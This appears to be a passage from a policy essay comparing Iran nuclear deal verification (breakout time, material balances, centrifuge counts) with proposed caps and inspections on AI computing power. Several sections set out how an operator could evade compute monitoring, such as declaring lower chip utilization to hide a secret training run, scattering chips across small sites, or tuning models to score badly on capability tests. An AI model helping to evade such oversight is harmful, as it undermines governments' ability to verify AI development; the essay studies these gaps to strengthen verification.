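The limit on machines allowed Iran to produce far more than 300 kg a year. In a year, 5,060 SWU yields about 1,080 kg of uranium at 3.67%, or 1,600 kg as gas, so Iran could reach 300 kg in about ten weeks. It then had to sell the excess abroad in return for natural uranium or dilute it to the natural level. Fuel assemblies made in Iran did not count toward the 300 kg if a technical group under the Joint Commission agreed that Iran could not readily turn them back into gas.

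### The 60% stock

Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, and by 17 May 2025 the IAEA estimated its stock at that level at 408.6 kg. In *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, Lincy and Milhollin (2025) calculate that turning some of this into fuel for one weapon would take 96 SWU, compared with about 4,000 SWU from natural uranium. They assume 20 kg of 90% uranium per weapon instead of the IAEA's 28 kg, so both SWU figures are lower than the ones above. They estimate that Iran's production plants could do about 130 SWU a day, enough for five weapons in about a week. These figures describe the program just before the attacks of June 2025.

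Suppose Iran had gone back to 5,060 IR-1s but kept its stock of uranium enriched to 60%. On Lincy and Milhollin's figures, which rate the IR-1 at 0.8 SWU per year, those machines would have needed about nine days to enrich enough uranium for each weapon. Restoring the original cap on machines would therefore have restored almost none of the original warning time.

Removing the stock helps a great deal but may no longer be enough. *Coming Up Short* assumes that Iran could install six cascades a month, the pace the IAEA reported in 2025, using machines that each do about 6 SWU a year. That would add roughly 6,000 SWU per year of capacity every month, more than the deal allowed in total. Breakout would take four to five months if Iran started from the deal's limits on machines and stock, and perhaps six or seven if it started with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium. These estimates depend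 on Iran having the centrifuges, or the parts and factories to make them, and outsiders can't confirm that it still does.

So the effectiveness of a limit on installed machines also depends on how fast the owner could install more. Data centers compare well in this respect, at least for new construction. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build.

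### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time is the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade gas for one bomb. The state would still have to turn the gas into metal parts, which the IAEA estimates in its safeguards glossary would take one to three weeks if the factories exist and the engineers have practiced. The Arms Control Association estimates that building a deliverable weapon would take several months or more, and doubts that any state would break out for a single untested bomb. By that reasoning, Iran would have needed longer than its one-year breakout time to build a useful arsenal.

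Foreign governments would not have the whole year to respond, however. Heinonen thought the IAEA would notice an open violation within about two weeks, and that its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to hide the violation, inspectors might have to rely on dust samples from the plant. Laboratory results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and Iran's explanations would take at least one more. That would leave about nine months to respond if breakout took twelve months, and no time if it took three.

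### Accounting for what the machines have made

A capacity limit only puts an upper bound on what a plant produced. The IAEA determines actual output by accounting for the uranium, which enters and leaves an enrichment plant as uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders. Inspectors weigh a random selection of cylinders, usually on the operator's scales, which they first check with sealed weights. They measure enrichment with radiation detectors and send some samples to a laboratory.

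At least once a year, the operator takes a complete inventory and the IAEA checks it. The difference between the books and the inventory is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

If a plant starts with 2,000 kg of uranium, receives 9,000 kg, ships 8,500 kg and ends with 2,490 kg, its MUF is 10 kg. Some difference is normal because no measurement is exact and a little uranium sticks to the pipes. The IAEA's glossary gives the expected uncertainty for an enrichment plant as 0.2%. On 9,000 kg that is 18 kg, so a MUF of 10 kg would not be suspicious by itself.

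That plant is about the size of the one the Iran deal allowed. At a plant a thousand times larger, big enough to fuel about 40 power reactors, 0.2% of the uranium is 18 tonnes. The IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as a significant quantity, so someone could remove enough raw material for a bomb without the loss showing up in the material balance, though it would still need to be enriched somewhere.

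The balance also misses uranium that is never recorded. An operator could feed in undeclared uranium and take out undeclared product while every declared cylinder still matched its record. Inspectors at some plants therefore also calculate a balance of separative work, as described in the IAEA's guidance for designers of enrichment plants. They work out how many SWU the declared feed, product and tails represent and compare the total with the plant's capacity.

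Suppose the operator of a plant with a capacity of 5,060 SWU per year declares a year's output of 800 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, with tails at 0.3%. Making it took about 3,760 SWU, which leaves 1,300 SWU unexplained. The machines may have been idle or broken. If the operator was secretly using them to enrich natural uranium, they did about a quarter of the work needed for a bomb. Even without a cap, inspectors who know a plant's capacity can calculate how much enrichment could have been hidden.

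### Commercial plants without a cap

Countries with commercial enrichment plants generally accept this accounting but have no limit on how many centrifuges they install. Under an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement, the government must send the IAEA the plant's design before construction and report later changes. Inspectors can check the plant's capacity but have no authority over how large it is.

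Inspectors look for three kinds of cheating: removing uranium from the declared flow, making extra fuel-grade uranium from undeclared feed, and enriching above the declared maximum. Apart from the yearly inventory, they usually visit either monthly or several times a year without warning. The operator has to make all uranium entering and leaving available for checking, and inspectors verify a random sample of at least 20% of it.

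Access to the centrifuge halls was the hardest part to arrange, because centrifuge design is both a commercial secret and a proliferation risk. In 1980, six holders of centrifuge technology joined the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Menzel (1984) recounts in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that after two and a half years they agreed on a limited number of unannounced visits to the halls. Inspectors look for new pipes, valves and places to withdraw gas, and they may follow a fixed route that keeps the most sensitive equipment out of sight. Since 1996 they have also wiped surfaces to check for particles of uranium enriched above the declared level.

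This is the nuclear practice closest to the proposals for limiting how AI companies use their chips. It shows that competitors can agree to inspections of secret equipment, and that inspectors can check how a plant is used without reducing its capacity.

It provides much less delay, however. A plant with a capacity of 5 million SWU per year does 5,000 SWU in about nine hours. Rearranging the cascades and filling them with gas would take far longer, but the enrichment itself would add little delay. The IAEA acknowledges in its guidance that some plants could make a significant quantity faster than inspectors used to assume. Governments tolerate this in countries they trust. They did not trust Iran, so they wanted a cap there, because a cap gives them time to act on what the accounts reveal.

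### The same calculation for a training run

The closest AI counterpart of a significant quantity is a training run of a chosen size, such as 10^27 FLOP, which is about twice the estimated size of the run that produced Grok 4. A 100-megawatt site using only H100s at 40% utilization would need very roughly 400 days to complete a run of that size. The figure depends on the number format and on what the 100 megawatts cover.

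| What the 100 MW covers | H100s | Days at 8 bits | Days at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers only | 77,000 | 190 | 380 |
| Whole site, total power 1.2 times IT power | 56,000 | 260 | 520 |
| Whole site, total power 1.4 times IT power | 48,000 | 300 | 610 |

A 1-gigawatt site would need roughly 40 days if it could keep ten times as many chips equally busy. The same arithmetic at 8-bit precision gives about ten days for the largest known data center, which Epoch AI rates at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

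For a given chip, a power cap works much like a centrifuge cap. If inspectors discovered a prohibited run 30 days after it began, they would have about a year to stop it at the 100-megawatt site and about ten days at the gigawatt site.

A partly trained model saves time, as a stock of enriched uranium does. A developer with a model already trained with 8 × 10^26 FLOP could reach 10^27 at the smaller site in 80 days instead of 400. A treaty would therefore have to count the operations spent on earlier versions of a model as well as the latest run. Otherwise a company could divide one large run into several permitted ones.

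### The amount of computing needed keeps falling

The comparison is much weaker on how much work a dangerous product takes. For uranium, the SWU per kilogram are fixed, though the amount of uranium in a bomb is less so. Lincy and Milhollin assume 16 kg in the finished core, but cite experts who think designers of medium skill could use only 7 kg if they accepted a smaller explosion. Better design could cut the enrichment work by a little more than half.

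In AI, the work needed for a given level of ability falls by more than that every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then described each model's capability C in terms of its training computation F:

C = k · ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimated k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by a single method at different sizes. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on k, and across the three families it ranges from no improvement to a factor of 50.

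Other estimates vary just as widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a factor of 3.2 a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models, excluding the effect of better hardware. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the smallest training run that reaches each level of capability.

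The next table applies these rates to the 100-megawatt site. It gives the time the same H100s would need to match a model that originally took them 400 days to train.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computing needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 times | 125 days | 39 days |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 67 days | 11 days |
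| Epoch AI | 10 times | 40 days | 4 days |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 days | Under 3 hours |

Even at the lowest rate, the cap loses about 90% of its delaying effect in two years with no new chips. More efficient chips would shorten the times further. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments limiting computing would have to keep lowering the threshold for a dangerous run, and that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough for one. If a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, this kind of limit would probably be unworkable.

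Small clusters may benefit less than these rates imply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs grow: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. If so, someone restricted to a small cluster would not get most of the benefit. But Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues infer what happens at 10^23 FLOP from runs of no more than 10^18.

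A cap may also be better at holding back the strongest models than at preventing developers from reaching a fixed level of ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the minimum compute needed for a given test score has fallen rapidly. Yet most of the best models' lead still comes from scale, which explains 88% of performance at the frontier, up from 77% earlier. Someone who fears the next, more capable model therefore has more reason to favor a capacity limit than someone who fears that many groups will soon match today's best.

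### A model can be copied

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A material balance can reveal the theft of 10 kg of uranium because the closing inventory falls by 10 kg, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. Iran's 300 kg stockpile limit also has no good equivalent for models. Iran could ship its excess uranium abroad or dilute it while inspectors watched, but a company that deletes a model in front of inspectors has not shown that it deleted every copy.

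A finished model can also reduce the computing needed to train the next one, whereas enriched uranium doesn't reduce the work needed to enrich a fresh batch. In distillation, developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took only 3% of the computing used to train the original.

Capacity still matters after training because every running copy needs chips. Someone who stole a model and had only a small cluster could use it, but could not serve millions of people or run a large team of AI agents. A power cap would still limit how much work AI does, even where it could no longer limit who has a dangerous model.

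### Computing leaves no mark like enrichment

Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment without relying on the operator's word. The Iran deal allowed the IAEA to install instruments that measured enrichment continuously as gas flowed through the pipes. Inspectors can also measure enrichment from dust. Lincy and Milhollin note that in January 2023, inspectors took samples at Fordow that contained particles enriched to as much as 84%. The IAEA investigated and later verified that Iran had not accumulated any uranium above 60%.

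An operation in a dangerous training run looks like an operation in a harmless one, and an inspector can't determine the total FLOP from the finished weights. Inspectors could instead test what the model can do, which is arguably closer to what matters. But developers already tune models to do well on particular tests, and under a limit they would have a reason to tune them to do badly. Tests can also miss abilities that their designers didn't think to look for.

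### Chip-hours as a material balance

Supporters of AI verification respond to much of this by arguing that inspectors who can't weigh the product can still account for the work, as the IAEA does with its balance of separative work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that operators declare what their chips have done. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared jobs on separate, secured computers to check the declarations. They would then add up the computing in the declared jobs and compare it with an expected total, estimated from instruments such as power meters.

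With 56,000 H100s, a 100-megawatt site has about 490 million chip-hours available in a year. At 8 bits and 40% utilization, small gaps in the account could conceal a lot of work:

| Chip-hours unaccounted for | FLOP they could hide in a year |
|---|---|
| 0.2%, the uncertainty expected at an enrichment plant | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 6%, the error Larsen and Dean hope to achieve | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^26 |

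An account accurate to 6% would easily expose a secret run of 10^27 FLOP, but it would be useless for enforcing the 10^24 FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. Even an account as precise as an enrichment plant's would not be accurate enough to enforce that ceiling.

The account also has fewer cross-checks than the one for uranium. Chips have no feed or tails to weigh, so inspectors would depend entirely on the balance of work, which the IAEA uses only at some plants and alongside other measurements. That balance depends on utilization. Suppose an operator declares that its jobs ran at 30% utilization when they ran at 40%. Each job then took only three quarters of the logged time. Over a year, the operator could use the remaining quarter for a secret run of about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could not detect the run from the power meter, because the chips would be busy the whole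 time, matching the log.

To catch this, inspectors would need to know how efficiently a given job can run on given chips. Baker and colleagues list that as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool the partial reruns. They think states could eventually solve both, and would combine the accounting with devices that monitor traffic between chips, protection for whistleblowers and interviews with staff. They expect a determined operator could get around the technical checks until then.

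## Counting declared machines and finding undeclared ones

Inspectors can audit separative work or chip-hours only at sites they know about. A government could obey every limit at its declared plants while running a few thousand more centrifuges in an undeclared building. The Iran deal therefore gave the IAEA a running count of centrifuges, starting at the workshops that made them, so that inspectors could notice a missing machine even if they didn't know where it had gone.

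### Following each centrifuge

When the deal took effect, Iran owned thousands more centrifuges than the deal allowed it to run. Under the annex published by the EEAS, it put the extra machines in a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. The hall also held surplus pipes, valves, pressure sensors and frequency inverters, the electronics that drive the centrifuge motors. Storing this equipment made sense because centrifuges are of little use until someone connects them in a cascade.

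An operator could divert a working centrifuge by reporting it as broken, collecting a replacement and moving the original elsewhere. To prevent this, the IAEA had to confirm each failure before Iran removed the machine. Iran could then replace an IR-1 only with another IR-1 from storage, one for one. If the stock of spares fell to 500, Iran could make new IR-1s, but no faster than machines were failing on average, and it could not raise the stock above 500.

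Inspectors could visit the relevant buildings at Natanz every day if they asked. Iran was allowed to enrich uranium only there for 15 years, so any cascade at another site, however small, would have been a violation.

The count began with two centrifuge parts that are hard to make. Rotor tubes are the cylinders that spin, and bellows are flexible joints that connect shorter tubes into a longer rotor. Iran had to declare all its tubes and bellows and report every change, and the IAEA could count and number the parts. Iran also had to declare the flow-forming machines that shape metal into thin tubes, the filament-winding machines that wrap fiber into tubes, and the mandrels, or cores, that give the tubes their shape. The IAEA could monitor this production equipment continuously.

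Together these rules allow a simple calculation:

machines missing = (opening inventory + machines made − confirmed failures) − (machines installed + machines stored)

Suppose inspectors start with 18,000 centrifuges, see 300 new ones leave the workshops and confirm 400 failures. They should find 17,900 machines in the halls and in storage. Weighing uranium always leaves some uncertainty, but centrifuges can be counted exactly, so none should be missing. The weak point is the opening inventory, which would omit any machine that Iran hid before the count began.

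The parties planned to keep watching the supply of parts long after the limit on running machines had ended.

| Rule | Years from January 2016 |
|---|---|
| Limit of 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz | 10 |
| Monitoring of stored machines, and daily access to Natanz | 15 |
| Monitoring of rotor tubes, bellows and the equipment that makes them | 20 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 |

The last rule gave inspectors a separate way to check for hidden enrichment plants. Such a plant needs uranium as well as centrifuges, and inspectors could follow uranium concentrate from the mills to the plant that turned it into gas. They could not check for hidden data centers this way, because a data center uses no comparable material.

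If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, it could ask Iran for an explanation and then for access. The two sides had 14 days to settle the matter. The Joint Commission then had seven days to advise, by a vote of at least five of its eight members if necessary, and Iran had three more days to comply. The process could therefore take 24 days from the request for access. That delay is tolerable where someone has enriched uranium, because the particles are hard to remove completely. It would be riskier with AI, because an owner could truck the chips away in that time. Inspectors could tell from the power lines and cooling equipment that the building had been a data center, but not what its chips had done.

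Verifying the Iran nuclear deal was inexpensive by the standards of both the uranium enrichment and AI data-center industries. The IAEA estimated in 2022 that it cost €9.8 million a year, including the wider inspection rights Iran had accepted.

### Storage instead of destruction

Iran kept its surplus centrifuges and could break out faster by reinstalling them. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran would need 12 months to break out with its permitted IR-1s, or seven months if it also reinstalled its stored IR-2m machines, which the Institute thought likely in a breakout.

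A rough calculation gives the same answer. Iran's six large IR-2m cascades contained about 1,000 machines. At the Institute's 2016 rating of 3.7 SWU per year each, they would add 3,700 SWU a year to the 5,060 from the IR-1s. Together, the machines could do in 6.9 months what the IR-1s alone would do in 12. About 1,000 machines in storage could therefore reduce other governments' warning time by five months, less whatever time Iran needed to reinstall them.

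Inspectors would probably have noticed immediately if Iran had started to empty the storage hall. Governments could have learned from monitoring that a breakout had begun, but the extra machines would still have shortened it by months.

Iran's long-term plan suggests why the parties accepted storing centrifuges instead of destroying them. From year 11, Iran was to take IR-2m and IR-4 machines out of storage and begin enriching with them, so if it had destroyed them, it would have had to build replacements. The deal used a stronger method on one IR-1 cascade at the Natanz pilot plant. Iran removed the rotors and filled the pipes with epoxy resin, which left the cascade in place but unusable.

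A power cap would raise the same question each time an owner upgraded. When the 1-gigawatt site in the earlier example switches to Rubin chips, its owner removes 562,000 working H100s, enough to fill a second site of the same size. A treaty could require the owner to destroy them or sell them to another monitored site. Destruction would be easier to accept than it was for Iran's centrifuges, because old chips lose much of their value once better ones are on sale. Storing the chips under seal would leave the owner with a reserve that needed only a building, power and cooling to run again.

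Spares are harder to limit at this scale. Iran's 500 spare IR-1s were about a tenth of the number it could run at Natanz. A tenth of 562,000 chips is about 56,000, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center. The owner could also report working chips as failed and move them elsewhere. Assuming 5% of the site's chips fail each year, the owner would need about 28,000 replacements annually, and inspectors would have to see all 28,000 broken chips to rule out diversion.

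The replacement rule caused disputes even in Iran's case. In 2016 the Institute wrote that Iran seemed to be making, or trying to make, more centrifuge parts than its repairs justified. The dispute was partly about what it meant for production to be "consistent" with Iran's plan, a word that neither the plan nor the deal defined. A rule for chips would need to state how many spares are allowed and how to calculate the failure rate.

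### The missing records

Iran stopped carrying out the deal's extra monitoring on 23 February 2021. For a time, the loss looked temporary, because the IAEA and Iran agreed that the cameras would keep running and that Iran would hold the recordings under IAEA seal. If the deal resumed, inspectors could compare the recordings with Iran's own account of what it had made.

The gaps in monitoring soon became harder to repair. In June 2021, an incident at Karaj, where Iran made centrifuge parts, damaged some of the monitoring equipment and destroyed data. The IAEA installed new cameras that December but could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in between. Inspectors also installed cameras at a new workshop in Isfahan in January 2022, but without the recordings, the IAEA (2022) could not tell whether production there had begun.

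In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove all 27 cameras installed under the nuclear deal. The IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's account if the cameras returned within three or four weeks, but they did not. By November, the IAEA wrote that any new starting count would take considerable time and remain uncertain, and would become more uncertain the longer the gap lasted. Lincy and Milhollin note that a few cameras returned to the production plants in May 2023, but Iran still withheld the recordings.

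Meanwhile, inspectors continued to count the installed machines accurately. In November 2022 they confirmed that Iran had added ten IR-1 centrifuges to each of four cascades at its main plant, a total of 40 among thousands. But they did not know how many more centrifuges the workshops had made.

The difference between machines installed and machines made matters because a secret plant needs few of them. Iran Watch's count of about 11,400 IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges in May 2025 covers only those that Iran had installed. If Iran had made 3,000 more, the declared halls would have looked the same. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that 3,000 IR-2m machines could enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb in four months. There is no public evidence that Iran has such a reserve, but the count can no longer rule one out.

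Even complete cooperation might not have closed the gap. Inspectors can't examine a centrifuge that Iran says it never made. Invoices and workshop logs help only if Iran kept them honestly, and the cameras were meant to check them. By September 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made and still held. Some of the older recordings may no longer exist. The IAEA had left them under seal at the sites they came from, and the attacks of June 2025 hit buildings at several of those sites, including the Tehran Research Center and a workshop at Isfahan.

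For AI, this is a strong reason to start counting chips well before any cap takes effect. A register begun on the first day of a treaty would have to rely on owners' statements about chips they had bought years earlier.

### Electricity as a sign of activity

Enrichment was once hard to hide because it took so much power. Gaseous diffusion needs about 50 times as much electricity per SWU as a modern centrifuge plant, according to the World Nuclear Association figures used in the table.

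| Enrichment work per year | Average draw by diffusion | Average draw by centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 SWU, the official capacity of Iran's permitted IR-1s | 1.4 MW | 29 kW |
| 12,000 SWU, Lincy and Milhollin's hidden plant | 3.4 MW | 68 kW |
| 7.5 million SWU, France's Georges Besse II plant | 2,100 MW | 43 MW |

Even if the IR-1 used ten times as much power per SWU as a modern machine, 5,060 of them would draw only 290 kilowatts.

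At full production, France's old diffusion plant needed the output of three or four reactors at the neighboring Tricastin power station, according to La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*. The centrifuge plant that replaced it should need only a small fraction of one reactor's output.

The American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge was even more conspicuous for its time. It covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to a passage by the researcher R. Scott Kemp quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). By Kemp's account, a centrifuge plant able to make one bomb a year could fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he concludes that centrifuges make a secret program enormously difficult to detect,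 and that governments may have to focus more on why states want bombs than on the technology they can buy.

Other signals from a centrifuge plant don't travel far. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) models the radiation from the motors of 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, the Pakistani design behind Iran's IR-2m. If the plant is unshielded, a detector should be able to pick up the radiation from between half a kilometer and three kilometers away. That could help confirm a suspicion about one building, but the range is too short for searching a whole country.

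Iran's newest declared plant shows how little outsiders can see. Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Seventeen months of satellite pictures have not answered either question. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network.

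A large AI site is much more like a diffusion plant than a centrifuge plant. The biggest one, with about 950 megawatts of IT power, draws roughly 30,000 times as much power as Iran's permitted centrifuges would at commercial efficiency. The owner can't hide the site just by burying the cables, because the site also needs large cooling equipment.

The advantage disappears at the small end. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, which would draw about 24 kilowatts, slightly less than the 5,060 IR-1s. Finding an unlisted group of 32 chips by its electricity use would be about as hopeless as finding the centrifuges. But the chips would be far less dangerous than a centrifuge plant, at least for training, because they would take more than a year to reach even 10^24 FLOP. Electricity use is therefore a good way to identify the sites that matter most for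 large training runs, but it works poorly for anything much smaller.

### Data centers from above

Epoch AI finds large sites through news reports, company statements, permits and satellite pictures. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI can find a site from a vague lead. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched pictures of the county for newly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those of an Amazon data center in Indiana.

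The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead covers heat from equipment other than the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Permits for diesel generators provide another check, since they list the number and size of the generators. But the largest sites increasingly have backup power well below their full load.

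Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates that a site draws 100 megawatts, there is about an 80% chance that the site draws between 71 and 140. Estimates this rough could expose a site running at three times its limit, but not one running 20% over, so an inspector would still need a meter to enforce the limit precisely.

Some errors are larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings could lead to the opposite error, because they can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but an owner who wanted to avoid notice would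 have a reason to keep using it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Estimates based on its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. Comparing substations narrowed the range. One was about the same size as a neighboring substation that the local utility had put at 150 megawatts, and the utility later confirmed plans to supply another 150.

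Memphis is also a small example of enforcement. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extras, and a satellite image from October showed 12. People could count the turbines without entering the site or learning anything about xAI's models. However, they had a published permit to compare with the photographs, and a more secretive country might not publish one.

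Inspectors can also use pictures to check a company's account of its progress. Khazna, a data-center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. But a picture taken 18 days earlier showed that parts of the foundation were still missing, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. The discrepancy may be due to what Khazna meant by "steel structures", but it would give an inspector a reason to ask.

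Satellite pictures can't show the chips inside a data center. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that this limits the pictures' usefulness for tracking computing power, while the Federation defends them as a check on buildings and construction. Both positions are reasonable. Pictures help directly with a cap in megawatts but much less with one in H100-equivalents, because a gigawatt site full of Rubins has 3.65 times the capacity of one full of H100s and could look much the same from above. This advantage of a power cap partly offsets its failure to account for better chips.

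The Federation suggests using thermal cameras, which could show whether a finished site is running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details 3.5 meters across, which is fine enough to tell individual buildings apart. Thermal images would not show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

Finding a site is harder without a lead. The Federation doubts that analysts could reliably pick out even very large data centers without knowing roughly where to look, since many of the buildings are generic. Epoch AI estimates that its database contains 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30 to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. But the best public catalog is still too incomplete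 to rule out a large undeclared site.

### Chips, memory and chipmaking tools

Epoch AI gets that 46% by comparing the capacity of the sites it has found with its estimate of all AI chips sold. This is a crude version of the centrifuge account because it measures how much of the factories' output is at known sites. A treaty could use serial numbers instead of estimates.

The finished chip is the most obvious counterpart of a rotor tube. Chips are hard to make, every AI data center needs thousands of them, and a few companies design nearly all of those sold. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, follow it to a declared site and check a random sample of the chips there. Baker and colleagues list such checks as one way to verify that no chips have gone to undeclared data centers. Chipmakers could supply much of a chip register from their own records, whereas the IAEA had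 to number the tubes in Iran.

The register would have to be very complete, because even 1% of the world's chips would be enough for a large training run. The Decoder reported a world total of about 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. One percent of that is 150,000, and at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, that many H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in a little over three months. They would also draw more than 200 megawatts, so a single site holding them all would be hard to hide from satellites. The register and satellite imagery can therefore each cover some of what the other misses, provided the chips stay together.

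Memory shipments could provide a second count of AI chips. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. If a model of AI chip needs eight stacks and the suppliers ship 8 million for it, the chipmaker can have built at most a million chips. An inspector who found a million stacks missing would know to look for up to 125,000 chips. The check would miss designs such as the Groq 3, which keeps its memory inside the processor.

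Chipmaking tools are the counterpart of Iran's flow-forming machines. The most advanced factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML has long been their only commercial supplier. A list of these machines would help inspectors find every factory that could make the best chips. But the same machines also print processors for phones and laptops, so inspectors would learn little about the number of AI chips by counting them. They would have to watch what each factory made. Camera monitoring was easier under the Iran deal because the declared equipment was there to make centrifuge parts.

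Another option is to make undeclared chips useless. With the renewable licenses that Aguirre favors, a hidden data center would soon shut down. According to Baker and colleagues, governments would still have to find chip factories and older chips without such locks, and the locks would have to withstand an owner with full physical access. Such protections have a mixed record so far. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Baker and colleagues think making the locks dependable could require replacing millions of chips.

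They treat satellite pictures as only a supplement and give more weight to whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. People may be a better source on large data centers than on centrifuge plants. Kemp thinks a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. A gigawatt data center takes far more builders, suppliers and electricians, and any of them might talk, though a government that punishes leaks severely could keep many of them quiet.

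### Many small sites

Spreading centrifuges across several buildings makes them harder to find by any method that looks for buildings. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges need about 32,000 square feet, twice the area of a professional hockey rink. Iran could instead put 1,000 in each of three smaller buildings. It would lose little by doing so, because each group could enrich uranium on its own.

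An AI company could divide 100 megawatts evenly among 100 sites. Each 1-megawatt site would hold about 500 H100s, or at most ten racks of Nvidia's newer chips, and could fit inside an ordinary commercial building, without the rows of generators and the large substation that make a big site easy to identify. The Federation's methods are designed for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

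Splitting AI chips among several sites reduces efficiency more than splitting up centrifuges does, at least for training. Chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly, and links between distant buildings are slower than those inside one hall. Belfield warns that better methods of distributed training would reduce this penalty. The penalty is already small for running finished models, since each site can serve its own customers or host its own AI agents.

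A limit on the size of each site, such as the one in the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill, might encourage owners to build the small sites that are hardest to find. A government could instead limit the total size of each company's sites, but it would need to know about every site and who controls it. Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a data center even when it knows the building well, because companies rent computing from one another and keep the terms secret.

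The Iran deal avoided this problem by naming the only site where enrichment was permitted. The nearest equivalent would be to confine AI chips to listed buildings, and Scher and colleagues propose something close to this for any group of more than 16 H100s. The low threshold makes it laborious to avoid monitoring by scattering chips. Keeping 100,000 H100s in groups of 16 would take 6,250 separate locations, and the buyer would have to acquire the chips without anyone noticing the pattern. The threshold also brings universities and small companies under inspection, which one set in tens of megawatts would not.

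Spreading chips across many small sites affects a chip register less than it does a search for buildings. About 50,000 H100s use a hundred megawatts, and if they are undeclared, the same number is missing from the register whether they are in one hall or a hundred. To cap total power, a government could multiply the number of registered chips by the power each one needs, then check the large sites with meters and satellite pictures. It would have to count any chips it could not locate as running.

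## Whether a capacity limit lasts

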